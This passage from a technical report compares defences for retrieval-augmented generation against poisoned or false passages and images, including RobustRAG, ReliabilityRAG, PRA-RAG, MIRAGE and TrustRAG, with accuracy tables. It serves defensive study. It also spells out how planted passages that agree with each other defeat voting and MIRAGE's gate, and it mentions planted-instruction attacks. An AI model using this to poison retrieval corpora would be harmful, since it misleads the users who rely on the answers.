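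However, the detector can miss a persuasive false passage. In the Disneyland example, the passages raise the entropy from 1.02 to 1.13 bits, so CK-PLUG adjusts the token's probabilities. If the passages had made the model 95% sure of 1979, the entropy would have fallen and CK-PLUG would have left the probabilities unchanged, even with α at 1. This is another reason to generate the closed-book answer separately.

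CK-PLUG can also set α automatically, as the entropy with passages divided by the sum of the two entropies. On ordinary retrieval tasks this usually helped a little. For example, it raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on HotpotQA from 43.1% to 46.7%. In the Disneyland example it gives an α of 0.52, too low to keep 1983. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* retested CK-PLUG on three sets of questions with false passages. CK-PLUG was no more accurate than ordinary retrieval for Qwen2.5-7B, and its accuracy was 7 to 11 points lower for Llama 3.1 8B.

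### Adding the user's intent

Jin and colleagues propose Intent-Guided Decoding, which also takes account of whether the user wants the truth or wants to know what a document says. At each token, it calculates probabilities from the user's original prompt, from a prompt that tells the model to follow the most relevant snippet, and from three closed-book prompts, which it averages. It then adjusts the original probabilities:

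new probability ∝ P_original × (P_snippet / P_closed)^k

A positive k moves the answer towards the passages and a negative k towards memory. If the snippet and memory give similar probabilities, k is close to 0. Otherwise its sign depends on these odds:

odds of trusting the passages = d / (1 − d) × R_snippet / R_closed

Each R measures how certain the model is when it uses that source. The number d is the prior probability of trusting the passages. Jin and colleagues set it to 0.9 if the user asks the model to follow the document and 0.3 if the user wants the truth. With equal certainty and d at 0.3, the odds of trusting the passages are 0.43, so the system leans towards memory. The method then reduces the size of k if the favoured source looks unreliable, for instance when the three closed-book prompts give different answers.

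Before any of this, a filter returns the closed-book answer directly if the closed-book prompts mostly give the same answer, they make that answer at least three times as likely per token as the passage's answer, and the original prompt does not favour the passage's answer.

The table averages Jin and colleagues' results over three question sets with sound passages and three with false ones. The last column comes from putting the gain and loss into the break-even formula.

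| Model | Sound passages: ordinary → guided | False passages: ordinary → guided | Guided is better if π is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.7% → 82.3% | 17.3% → 65.7% | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.9% → 69.1% | 13.4% → 42.6% | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.2% → 81.4% | 30.0% → 73.9% | 0.10 |
| Phi-4 | 81.3% → 77.3% | 32.5% → 56.9% | 0.14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.7% → 79.7% | 35.6% → 58.8% | 0.14 |

The thresholds are rough because the sound and false passages were paired with different questions, but they are low enough to make the method attractive for a corpus with a moderate risk of corruption. For Qwen3-32B, full fallback would beat the method only if π were above about 0.89, because the closed-book answers scored 70.3% on the questions with false passages and 43.3% on the others.

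Averaged over the models, the method also reduced the share of answers that repeated the false passage from 57.9% to 22.5%, which matters if a planted answer does more harm than other wrong answers. With one closed-book prompt instead of three, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy with false passages fell from 73.7% to 54.5%.

Jin and colleagues don't report how long their method takes to run. It needs five sets of probabilities for every token instead of one, though the closed-book prompts are short. Like the other blending methods, it works only if the operator can change how the model picks each token, which most commercial services don't allow.

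### Training the model to resist

Training does the extra computation in advance, so the finished model answers from a single ordinary prompt. Knowledgeable-R1, the method in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025), uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give answers that earn a reward, in this case for matching the correct answer.

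For each training question, the model writes 16 answers without passages and 16 with them. The method rewards the best answers in each group, then pools the two groups and calculates how likely the model would have been to give each closed-book answer after reading the passages. If a closed-book answer scores above the pool's average, training makes the model more likely to give it even when the passages are provided.

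Most passages in ordinary training data are helpful, so closed-book answers usually score below average, and a model would learn to stop giving them. To prevent this, the method multiplies the penalties for closed-book answers by a number between 0.01 and 1, which it adjusts during training.

The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in the five kinds of situation the paper tested. "Standard training" is reinforcement learning on answers written with passages only.

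| Retrieved passages | No passages | Untrained, with passages | Standard training | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 27.7% | 65.7% | 77.6% | 75.1% |
| Wrong | 25.9% | 13.5% | 26.9% | 43.9% |
| Contradictory | 29.7% | 59.5% | 75.3% | 76.3% |
| Irrelevant | 64.5% | 62.2% | 66.5% | 67.6% |
| Partly irrelevant | 20.9% | 20.4% | 27.9% | 31.5% |

On the multi-step questions in the first two rows, Knowledgeable-R1 scored 17 points higher than standard training when the passages were wrong and 2.5 points lower when they were correct, so it is the better choice if π is above about 0.13. The gain with wrong passages was larger on questions the untrained model had answered correctly without passages. When given wrong passages, the untrained model got 32% of these questions right, compared with 58% after standard training and 90% after Knowledgeable-R1.

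However, Knowledgeable-R1 did better with the wrong passages, answering 43.9% of those questions correctly, compared with 36.7% without them. A multi-step question needs several facts, and a passage that misstates one may still supply another.

Accuracy on questions with wrong passages rose with the share of wrong passages in the training data, from 17% when 1% were wrong to 29% at 25% and 44% at 50%. In this test, accuracy with correct passages also rose, from 72% to 75%. The paper argues that the model learns a real decision rule instead of learning to discount passages in general, because it improved on standard training even at 1%. But if the model had learned a complete rule, its accuracy would not depend so much on the share of wrong passages in training.

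Training Knowledgeable-R1 on eight high-end processors took 24% longer than training with the standard method. An operator needs access to the model's parameters and labeled questions with both true and false passages. The test mostly used the same kinds of false passages as the training, so it doesn't show how well the model would resist new kinds written by an attacker.

### A system that can refuse

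None of these methods is designed to decline to answer when both sources are poor. Dai and colleagues designed BRIDGE to have that option too. A component called the allocator first assigns percentages to retrieval and the model's own knowledge based on the question, with the two adding up to 100%. BRIDGE then generates sub-questions, sends more of them to the source with the higher percentage, and compares the results with the text it already has.

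If the two sources broadly agree, BRIDGE uses both. Otherwise it calculates two trust scores:

trust in retrieval = r(S_ret + 1 − S_own)

trust in own knowledge = (1 − r)(S_own + 1 − S_ret)

Here r is the share given to retrieval, S_ret measures how well the newly retrieved text matches the original passages, and S_own measures how well the newly generated text matches the model's earlier account. BRIDGE uses whichever source has the higher trust score, provided that score is above 0.5 for the model's own knowledge or at least 1.1 for the retrieved text. Otherwise it declines to answer, after up to three more searches in borderline cases.

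Suppose S_ret is 0.9 and S_own is 0.4. If r is 0.8, the trust score for retrieval is 1.2 and BRIDGE follows the documents. If r is 0.2, the trust scores are 0.3 for retrieval and 0.4 for the model's own knowledge, so BRIDGE declines.

On Dai and colleagues' test set, BRIDGE raised Qwen 72B's share of correct responses from 63% to 85%. Declining counted as correct when both sources were wrong, and the model declined in 62% of those cases, compared with only 19% without the decision rules. On ConflictBank, GPT-3.5-turbo with BRIDGE answered 75% of the questions correctly and declined the other 25%, so it gave no wrong answers. Every question in that set came with correct internal knowledge, so all of those refusals were unnecessary.

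These results overstate the system's performance in two ways. The test set supplied the "internal knowledge" as text, usually written by GPT-4-turbo from a known answer, so BRIDGE did not have to elicit the model's own knowledge. The allocator also learned from labels that mostly follow the type of question, with "own knowledge" for lasting facts and "retrieval" for recent changes, whether or not the passages were false. It therefore estimates how likely the model's knowledge is to be out of date, not how likely the corpus is to be corrupted. The trust scores don't fully make up for this, since several planted passages that agree with one another would produce a high S_ret.

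BRIDGE needed an average of 5.9 model calls per question. It uses only the text output of the model that writes the answer, so an operator could run it with a commercial service.

### Setting the balance from an estimate of π

None of the methods in this section takes as input an estimate of π for the individual question. Intent-Guided Decoding comes closest because it uses a prior probability d of trusting the passages, but it sets d by the type of request. The system by Pham Van and Tran that beat fixed rules earlier in this report takes the share of correct evidence as a setting, but for a whole corpus. The other methods infer trust from probabilities or similarity, or build it in through training data.

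An outside estimate matters because the two Disneyland cases have the same probabilities but opposite right answers. Information about the source, such as who can write to it or how often past audits found errors, could help tell the cases apart. The settings below follow from the earlier formulas for odds and break-even points, but none of these papers has tested them.

TrustMargin's threshold is the easiest to adapt. By the Bayesian rule described earlier, a passage multiplies the odds of its answer by (1 − π)/(πν), where ν is the probability that a corrupted passage would give this particular wrong answer. Leaving out the binding margin, the system should pick the retrieved answer if

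prior margin > ln [πν / (1 − π)]

In the example, the prior margin is −2.08. If ν is 1/3 and π is 0.06, the threshold is −3.85, so the system should answer 1979. Raising π to 0.31 raises the threshold to −1.90, so the system should keep 1983. TrustMargin's fixed threshold of −1.5 would be right if π were about 0.40 with the same ν, or about 0.18 with ν equal to 1. The formula assumes that the closed-book probabilities are calibrated. For answers longer than one token, it also needs the total log-probability of each answer, not the average per token.

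In Intent-Guided Decoding, an operator could replace d with a value that equals 0.5 at the break-even point:

d / (1 − d) = [(1 − π) / π] × [π* / (1 − π*)]

With the earlier π* of 0.24 for Qwen3-32B, d is 0.83 when π is 0.06, which favours the passages, and 0.41 when π is 0.31, which favours memory. The π* in this formula should be an average over many questions, because the two R terms already adjust for the model's certainty on each question and counting it twice would exaggerate it.

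Testing blending weights is safer than choosing one by formula. The operator can test several weights with sound and false passages, then use the one with the highest expected accuracy at the estimated π. Suppose Llama 3 8B knows 60% of the facts users ask about and always fails when both sources are wrong. Based on its TriState-Bench scores, a weight of 0.75 would give about 78% accuracy with sound passages and 11% with false ones. A weight of 0 would give 56% with either, so the higher weight is better if π is below about 0.32.

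Most of these adjustments need the model's probabilities. An operator who gets only text from a commercial model can still generate the two answers separately, then use the retrieved answer if π is below π* and the closed-book answer otherwise. This rule also works against a persuasive false passage, as long as the estimate of π doesn't come from the model that processed the passage.

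## Keeping the sound part of what was retrieved

Falling back on the closed-book answer wastes good evidence if only some of the retrieved passages are false. In the earlier example with a 10% error rate, 80% of the corrupted sets still have four sound passages out of five, and the answer may be in them. Several defences try to keep the sound passages by comparing all the retrieved passages and trusting what most of them support. This works only if the sound passages that answer the question outnumber the false ones that agree with each other.

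### Answering from one passage at a time

When a model reads all the passages in one prompt, a single false passage can change how it uses the others. RobustRAG, the method Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevents this by keeping the passages apart. It has three steps:

1. The system splits the passages into groups, by default with one passage in each.
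2. The model answers the question from each group alone, or replies "I don't know".
3. The system combines the answers by a rule that limits how much any one of them can count.

Multiple-choice questions are decided by majority vote. Suppose a retriever returns ten sound passages about Tokyo Disneyland. The model answers 1983 from six of them, misreads one and answers 1979, and finds no year in the other three. An attacker then plants passages that give 1979, and each one pushes the lowest-ranked remaining sound passage out of the top ten. The four sound passages that drop out give, in order, no year, 1983, no year and 1983.

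| Planted passages | Votes for 1983 | Votes for 1979 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 1983 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 1983 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 1983 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1983 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1979 |

The attacker wins with four passages out of ten because some of the sound passages don't vote.

For written answers, RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one, because a simple vote would treat "1983" and "it opened in April 1983" as different answers. By default, a keyword survives if it appears in at least a fifth of the answers, or in three of them if that is fewer. The model then answers the question again from the surviving keywords, without seeing any passage. If only five passages produce an answer, one mention is enough, so a single planted keyword can survive.

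Keywords lose too much information for long answers. Another version of RobustRAG adds up the probabilities the model gives each possible next token after reading each passage, and writes the token with the highest total. In long answers, if the top two totals are close, it writes the token the model would have chosen without any passages.

### What the certificate guarantees

RobustRAG comes with a certificate, a proof that no attack of a given size can change the result. In a vote with k′ planted passages, the attacker can't overturn the leading answer if it leads by more than k′ votes among the sound passages still in the set. With three planted passages in the table, the sound votes are 5 to 1, a lead of four, so the attacker can't change the answer from 1983. A fourth planted passage reduces the sound votes to 4 to 1, and a lead of three is not enough. The guarantee holds whatever the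 planted passages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works.

The certificate for keywords takes more computation. Some keywords are common enough to be kept under any attack of the assumed size, some are too rare to be kept even with the attacker's help, and the attacker can determine whether the rest are kept. The procedure tries every combination of the keywords in this last group, has the model answer from each, and certifies the question only if every answer is right.

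With one corrupted passage out of ten, Xiang and colleagues certified 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions, but only 26% to 38% of short-answer ones. Actual attacks did less damage than the certified worst case. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, one false passage lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy to 16% with ordinary retrieval, but the model answered 72% correctly with the keyword version of RobustRAG. RobustRAG's versions took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

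The operator has to assume a maximum number of planted passages. Certified accuracy fell as that number rose, and reached zero at five planted passages out of ten. Calculating certified accuracy requires the correct answers and a set of passages known to be sound, so an operator can calculate it for a test set but not for a live question. On a live question, a large lead shows only that the answer is stable. If four outdated pages outvote one current page, a single planted passage couldn't have decided the result, but the answer is still wrong.

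### Keeping the largest group without contradictions

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each passage separately, but uses these answers only to choose which passages to keep. A natural language inference (NLI) model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked passages.

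With ReliabilityRAG, the main model reads the chosen passages in full, which helps with long answers. Biographies written by Llama 3.2 3B scored 73 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG and 56 with RobustRAG. The method also protects short answers. On RealtimeQA, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with ordinary retrieval fell from 77% to 45% when the first of ten passages was false. With ReliabilityRAG, it fell from 76% to 70%.

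If the NLI model made no mistakes and corrupted passages always contradicted sound ones, the method would keep every sound passage and discard every corrupted one whenever sound passages were in the majority. Shen and colleagues also prove a weaker result for an NLI model with low error rates. If at most a fifth of the passages are corrupted, the chance of keeping a corrupted passage shrinks quickly as the number of passages grows. In simulations with ten passages, this risk stayed near zero with up to about three corrupted passages.

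Breaking ties by rank assumes that an attacker can't easily reach the top of the results. That is reasonable for web search, because search companies have fought manipulation for more than two decades. It is a poor assumption for a retriever that ranks only by similarity, because a planted passage may well come first, and the tie-break would then help the attacker.

Checking every set takes too long when there are many passages. For 50 passages, the system has the model answer from 20 random pairs and looks for the largest consistent group among those answers. It draws higher-ranked passages more often, and the top one makes up about 10% of the draws. If that passage is planted, about 81% of the pairs should be clean, and in theory there is at least a 98% chance that most of the 20 are.

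In a test with Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, however, an attack that planted instructions instead of a false fact succeeded about 22% of the time from the top position, compared with 1% from the bottom. This is probably because many sound passages did not answer the question. Pairs of these passages lead to "I don't know" answers, which the system removes, so the planted answer makes up a larger share of those that remain.

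### Finding the most typical group of passages

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the passages' vectors instead of their answers. It retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It joins the three vectors in each group into one long vector, then picks the group closest to most of the others, on the assumption that groups containing a planted passage will lie further away. It gives the model a weighted average of the chosen group's vectors as evidence. For a commercial model that accepts only text, another model first turns the average back into words.

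The method needs more than half of the groups to be free of planted passages. With one planted passage out of eight, 35 of the 56 groups (63%) are clean. With two, only 20 (36%) are clean, so the guarantee covers just one planted passage. Assuming clean and corrupted groups are clearly separated, it limits how far an attack can move the chosen vector, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the limit averaged about 70 degrees. Unrelated directions are 90 degrees apart, so a vector within the limit could still have a different meaning.

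The test results were more encouraging. In the best-known result, attacks succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 71% on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions. The table shows results for Mistral-7B when one of eight passages was planted.

| Question set | Ordinary retrieval: accuracy / attack success | RobustRAG | PRA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 26% / 46% | 66% / 9% | 62% / 1% |
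| MS MARCO | 33% / 18% | 66% / 12% | 63% / 1% |
| HotpotQA | 17% / 48% | 56% / 24% | 37% / 3% |

PRA-RAG let through the fewest attacks, but RobustRAG answered more questions correctly. The accuracy gap was largest on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one document, possibly because a group of three passages can leave one out. PRA-RAG is therefore the better choice mainly when a planted answer does much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

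Tan and colleagues also tested the method on 20 passages, four of them planted. Fewer than half of the groups were clean, so the guarantee didn't apply, but attacks still succeeded at most 3% of the time. The method can therefore work against existing attacks in cases the guarantee doesn't cover, but this test doesn't show that it would resist an attack designed for such cases.

### MIRAGE's graph of claims

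A passage can be mostly right and contain one false sentence. The methods so far keep or reject whole passages, or reduce them to short answers. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead treats every sentence as a separate claim, which suits questions that need several paragraphs to answer.

MIRAGE builds a graph in which each claim is a node. When two claims from different passages share enough words, an NLI model estimates how likely one is to support or contradict the other, and MIRAGE adds a supporting or contradicting edge, whichever is more likely. The check for shared words removes over 96% of the possible comparisons, which saves time but misses some pairs of claims that make the same point in different words.

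Next, the system looks for evidence against the eight most relevant claims. It searches for each one again, adding words such as "myth", "dispute" and "correction" to the query, and marks the claim down if the results contradict it.

It then gives every claim a score:

score = ln(1 + n) + 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × relevance

Here n is the number of other claims that support the claim being scored. Trust is a fixed value for the type of website, such as 0.9 for Wikipedia and 0.5 for an ordinary .com address, and relevance comes from the retriever. Agreement affects the score more than reputation does, since the first supporting claim adds 0.69 and moving from the least to the most trusted type of site adds only 0.35.

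To prune the graph, MIRAGE looks for the set of claims with the highest total of

scores + strength of supporting edges − strength of contradicting edges

It starts with all the claims and removes one at a time for as long as this raises the total.

Finally, a gate checks whether the surviving claims are good enough to use. It calculates the contradiction ratio, the number of contradicting edges divided by the total number of supporting and contradicting edges. If this ratio is at most 0.98 and the claims come from at least two website domains, the model writes its answer from the claims and cites them. Otherwise, it answers from its own knowledge, with instructions to be open about uncertainty.

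Eletter and colleagues give an example about Alan Turing with three sound passages and three false ones. Claims from Britannica and Wikipedia support each other and score 1.22 and 1.40. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's claim about the Turing machine has no support, but nothing contradicts it, so it scores 0.64. The three false claims, including one that Turing won a Nobel Prize, have no support and score about 0.3 each. MIRAGE drops the false claims and keeps the other three, which pass the gate because they come from three domains and don't conflict.

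### What the surviving claims add

The test used four sets of questions with long answers. For each question, the model got 20 passages, of which none, half or all were false. GPT-4o-mini wrote the false ones by making small changes to sound passages. Each score, from 0 to 100, combines how many of an answer's claims are correct with how much the answer covers. Each pair of numbers gives the scores for ordinary retrieval and MIRAGE.

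| Model | Closed-book | All sound | Half false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.9 | 85.3 → 87.6 | 53.9 → 83.4 | 39.9 → 78.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.3 | 82.7 → 83.6 | 54.4 → 80.5 | 37.7 → 73.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7 | 82.2 → 84.1 | 45.1 → 74.9 | 32.7 → 72.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.8 | 72.1 → 78.5 | 46.6 → 75.0 | 30.9 → 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6 | 70.6 → 76.4 | 41.7 → 71.9 | 25.1 → 70.3 |

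When all the passages were false, the gate blocked every set, so the scores in the last column are for closed-book answers. They are slightly higher than the ordinary closed-book scores because the fallback prompt includes an instruction to be more cautious. The gate blocked about 13% of the sound sets and 51% of the half-false ones.

The last column can therefore serve as a baseline for how much sorting the evidence improves on always falling back. With half the passages false, sorting raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 78.0 to 83.4 and the other models' scores by two to seven points. Most of MIRAGE's large improvement over ordinary retrieval came from not using bad evidence, and a smaller part came from keeping the good evidence. With sound passages, MIRAGE scored about ten points above its own fallback for GPT-4o-mini, so always falling back would still lower scores substantially in a mostly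 sound corpus.

It is less clear how well the gate would work elsewhere. The contradiction test rejects only extreme cases, since a ratio of 0.98 allows 49 contradicting edges for every supporting one. The domain test seems to matter more. Removing it lowered GPT-4o-mini's score with all-false evidence from 78.0 to 57.3, while removing the contradiction test lowered the score only to 74.2.

Eletter and colleagues don't report whether the false passages kept the web addresses of the originals. If the addresses were lost, MIRAGE would have treated all the false passages as coming from one unknown domain, and the gate would have blocked every set made up only of false passages for that reason alone. An operator should test the gate with false passages that have different, believable addresses.

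The false passages were also easier to catch than coordinated ones because GPT-4o-mini changed each passage separately, so two of them seldom made the same false claim. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that the system may treat falsehoods repeated across sources as trustworthy.

### The model's own knowledge as one more witness

TrustRAG and Astute RAG also draw on the model's own knowledge, which an attacker can't easily change after training. The model writes down what it knows about the question, and the system treats this text as one more document. TrustRAG (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first removes tight clusters of similarly worded passages. The model then groups the remaining passages with its own text, discards conflicting or irrelevant material and answers from whichever source it considers more reliable. Astute RAG (Wang and colleagues, 2024) has no clustering stage but combines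 the sources in a similar way.

The table shows the accuracy of Mistral Nemo 12B when an attacker had planted one false passage.

| Question set | Closed-book | Ordinary retrieval | TrustRAG, clustering only | TrustRAG, both stages | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 57% | 28% | 38% | 74% | 60% |
| Natural Questions | 70% | 42% | 46% | 67% | 69% |
| MS MARCO | 70% | 52% | 50% | 84% | 77% |

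Clustering alone helped little, because one passage doesn't form a cluster. Almost all the protection came from the model's own knowledge. On HotpotQA and MS MARCO, both full methods also beat the closed-book answer, so they must have kept useful evidence. On Natural Questions they did slightly worse than the closed-book answer, so using that answer would have been simpler and at least as accurate.

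The model's own text is useful as extra evidence only to the extent that the model knows the subject. Suppose a question has four options and the wrong ones are equally likely. By the earlier Bayesian rule, a model that is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds of its answer by 12, while a model that is right 30% of the time multiplies them by only 1.3. A system that counts the model's text as an ordinary document gives it the same weight in both cases.

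Astute RAG can reduce accuracy on news questions, even without an attack. In the RobustRAG tests, Mistral-7B answered only 8% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly on its own. When Shen and colleagues ran that question set with no attack, Mistral-7B scored 64% with ordinary retrieval and 43% with Astute RAG. GPT-4o-mini dropped from 77% to 60%, although Llama 3.2 3B gained two points. An operator should therefore use Astute RAG only for subjects where the model is highly accurate without retrieval.

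Adding the model's knowledge also doesn't ensure that the model will use it. In the MIRAGE tests with GPT-4o-mini, Astute RAG averaged about 70 when half the passages were false and 65 when all of them were. TrustRAG averaged 58 and 40 in the same two conditions. RobustRAG, whose short-answer version relies on the passages alone, averaged 50 and 29. All these scores are below the closed-book score of 75.9. In TrustRAG and Astute RAG, the model makes the final choice after reading the false passages, which can lead it to reject its own knowledge.

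### When the truth is outnumbered

All these methods require the truth to be corroborated, and most also require false passages to disagree with each other, but neither condition is safe to assume.

Shen and colleagues found the correct answer word for word in 31% of their search results for Natural Questions, 26% for RealtimeQA and 19% for TriviaQA. Some of the other results may have given the answer in different words, and many were short extracts that the search engine had cut off. But if only two or three passages out of ten support the correct answer, three planted passages that agree on a wrong one are enough to equal or outnumber them.

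In the SciFact and NFCorpus attacks described earlier, planted documents took close to half of the top ten places. That is more than the proofs for ReliabilityRAG and PRA-RAG allow, and about the level at which RobustRAG's certified accuracy falls to zero.

Accuracy falls even before the planted passages form a majority. Shen and colleagues rewrote the RealtimeQA results so that every sound passage contained the answer, then attacked four passages out of ten. ReliabilityRAG was about 52% accurate and RobustRAG about 26%. In Kumar and Sahaym's test, a similar detector removed a larger share of the sound passages than of the planted ones.

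The accuracy of a vote among retrieved passages depends heavily on whether the wrong passages agree with each other. Suppose five passages each give one of four answers, and the system picks the most common one, breaking ties at random. The table gives the chance that it picks the right answer.

| Chance that a passage is right | Independent errors, spread over three wrong answers | Independent errors, all giving the same wrong answer | All five copied from one source |
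|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 94% | 80% |
| 60% | 81% | 68% | 60% |
| 40% | 51% | 32% | 40% |

Voting improves on a single passage if most passages are right, even when the wrong ones agree with each other. But when most are wrong and agree on the same answer, voting does worse than picking a passage at random. Extra copies of a page add no evidence in either case.

MIRAGE has the same problem. The next table uses a modified version of its Turing example, in which the false claims support each other and contradict both Britannica and Wikipedia. It assumes that the NLI model is certain about every relation and that the search for counter-evidence finds nothing.

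| False claims | What survives pruning | Contradiction ratio | Result at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that don't support each other | The true account | 0 | Passes |
| Two that agree | Both accounts | 0.67 | Passes |
| Three that agree | The false account | 0 | Passes |

With two false claims that agree, removing any single claim lowers the total, so MIRAGE prunes nothing and the model gets both the true and the false claims. With three, the false claims have more support than the true ones, so MIRAGE removes Britannica and then Wikipedia, which eliminates the contradictions. The false claims come from three domains, so they also satisfy the gate. A low contradiction ratio after pruning can therefore mean either that the evidence was sound or that the pruning removed the true claims.

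Retrieving more passages can help against an attacker who has planted a fixed number. Five planted passages fill half of the top ten but only a tenth of the top 50. RobustRAG's certified accuracy rose as Xiang and colleagues increased the number of passages from 2 to 20, but the gains were smaller after ten because lower-ranked passages were less likely to contain the answer. Retrieving more passages also makes it more likely that a false passage is among them, so it makes sense only with a method that limits each passage's influence, and with ordinary retrieval it may simply raise π.

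### When the one correct passage is the outlier

Correct pages can be outnumbered even when nobody has attacked the corpus. When a company changes its chief executive, the first page to report it may contradict four older ones. RobustRAG would choose the old name by four votes to one, and ReliabilityRAG would remove the new page for contradicting the others. PRA-RAG would probably favour a group of old pages. MIRAGE would also drop the new claim, even if it came from a government site, because four contradictions lower its score by more than a high trust value can raise it. If the change came after the model was trained, the model's own knowledge would add a fifth vote for the old name.

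The operator can reduce this risk by comparing dates before counting votes. When the question is who holds a post now, a page from last year doesn't necessarily contradict one from this week, because both may have been true when they were written. The system could leave out the older pages or compare only pages from the same period. It would still need to check the newer pages, since an attacker can present a false claim as an update.

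Weighting each passage by the reliability of its source and counting copies only once also helps. Suppose an official register gives the new name and has a 1% chance of being wrong. Four blogs give the old name, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. With three equally likely wrong answers, the Bayesian rule gives the register a multiplier of 297 and each blog a multiplier of 7.

If the blogs are independent, their combined multiplier is 7⁴, or 2,401, and the old name has a probability of about 89%. If all four copied the same article, they count as one source with a multiplier of 7, and the new name has a probability of about 97%. The passages and their votes are identical in both cases, so a system that only compares the passages' answers can't determine which name is more likely.

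Evidence of copying has to come from elsewhere, such as shared wording, publication dates, common owners or links to the same original. The number of domains is only a rough guide to independence, since copies of one article can appear on several sites, as the promotional network's did. If the operator can't tell whether the supporting passages are independent, it is safer to count them as one source when estimating π.

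## Deciding whether to use images as well as text

A retrieved image usually comes with a caption, a title and the address of its source page. The image or any of this text can be false, yet a photograph beside an article can look like further support for the article. An operator who retrieves images has to decide whether text and images together give a better answer than text alone, and whether either answer is better than the closed-book one.

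Whether to use images as well as text depends mainly on where the answer is. If the retrieved text contains it, adding an image changes little, whether the image is accurate or false. If the answer appears only in an image, a false image can do as much damage as a false passage.

### A test with sound and false images

*Trust Before Fusion* tests this choice most directly. Eletter and colleagues built a benchmark, QIMG-7, from 110 questions that take several sentences to answer, such as a request for information about the Palace of Versailles. Fifty come from LongFact, a set of broad questions about people, events and concepts, and 20 come from each of three other sets.

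Every question appears in 16 conditions. The text is either sound or false, and each version comes with either a sound image or one of seven false ones. Two of the seven use unedited pictures, either with a false caption or taken from another question. The other five alter the picture, for instance by changing what the scene shows or writing a false statement on it. Two members of the team checked 56 of the false images. They judged about four in five to be on topic and about three in four to contain a false fact, but only two in three to be believable.

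In each condition, GPT-4o-mini wrote a closed-book answer, a text-only answer and a text-and-image answer. It then marked every answer against sound reference evidence, giving 1 for a supported answer, 0.5 for a partly supported one, 0.25 for an uncertain one and 0 for an unsupported one.

### Five ways to choose between the answers

The study compared five methods for choosing an answer. None of them needs training, and none looks at the picture itself when it chooses.

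Answer Consensus keeps the answer whose wording is closest to that of the other two. The Cascaded Router instead prompts a model to judge whether the evidence looks consistent and trustworthy. If the output is no, the router returns the closed-book answer. Otherwise, it uses a second prompt to pick one of the three answers. Both prompts instruct the model to ignore its own knowledge and judge only the evidence.

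TextTrust reads only the question and the passages. A model labels the text trustworthy, conflicting, weak or suspicious. TextTrust gives the text-only answer if the label is "trustworthy" and the closed-book answer otherwise.

Field-Selector gives the model more to work with: the question, the passages, the image's caption, title and source page, and all three answers. The model fills in a form that rates the text and the image, notes any conflicts, scores each answer and proposes a choice. A fixed rule then uses only two of those fields, the text rating and the proposed choice:

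1. If the text is conflicting, suspicious or weak, give the closed-book answer.
2. Otherwise, if the proposed choice is the text-only answer or the answer from text and image, give that one.
3. In every other case, including a missing or garbled reply, give the closed-book answer.

Soft-Conductor uses a similar form but can also write a new answer from the claims it considers reliable.

The table gives scores averaged over the four question sets and all eight images. The last column is the estimated cost of answering 1,000 questions at GPT-4o-mini's prices.

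| Method | Sound text | False text | Average | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 0.768 | 0.765 | 0.766 | $0.08 |
| Text only | 0.920 | 0.430 | 0.675 | $0.15 |
| Text and image | 0.908 | 0.490 | 0.699 | $0.56 |
| Answer Consensus | 0.908 | 0.481 | 0.695 | $0.79 |
| Cascaded Router | 0.858 | 0.730 | 0.794 | $1.04 |
| TextTrust | 0.836 | 0.765 | 0.800 | $0.23 |
| Field-Selector | 0.881 | 0.751 | 0.816 | $1.14 |
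| Soft-Conductor | 0.875 | 0.732 | 0.804 | $1.26 |

Answer Consensus did no better than always using text and image. Two of its three candidate answers come from the same passages, so when the passages are false, those two tend to resemble each other and outvote the closed-book answer.

Field-Selector has the highest average, but its lead of 1.5 points over TextTrust is within the margin of error (−0.6 to 3.6 points). Its advantage is clear with sound text, where it scored 4.5 points higher. TextTrust fell back on the closed-book answer for every set of false passages. Its score with sound text is a little under halfway between the closed-book and text-only scores, so it probably rejected about half of the sound sets too. At a fifth of the cost, TextTrust is a reasonable first choice for an operator who worries more about false text than about losing some of the benefit of sound text.

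### How little the images mattered

The next table separates the effects of false text and false images. The columns with a false image average over the seven kinds.

| Method | Both sound | Only image false | Only text false | Both false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and image | 0.904 | 0.908 | 0.479 | 0.491 |
| Cascaded Router | 0.836 | 0.861 | 0.744 | 0.729 |
| Field-Selector | 0.904 | 0.878 | 0.766 | 0.749 |

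False text lowered the score of the answer based on both text and image by 42 points. When the text was sound, false images changed no method's score by more than 2.6 points. Two of the three methods in the table scored slightly higher with false images, but this is probably noise.

The image still seems to help when the text is false, since the answer from text and image scored 0.490, compared with 0.430 for the text-only answer. Accurate information in the image can't explain most of this gain, because seven of the eight images were false. An image may make the model rely less on the passages and more on what it already knows about the subject. In a side test on LongFact, a model that saw only the question and an image did surprisingly well, which Eletter and colleagues attribute to the model's own knowledge.

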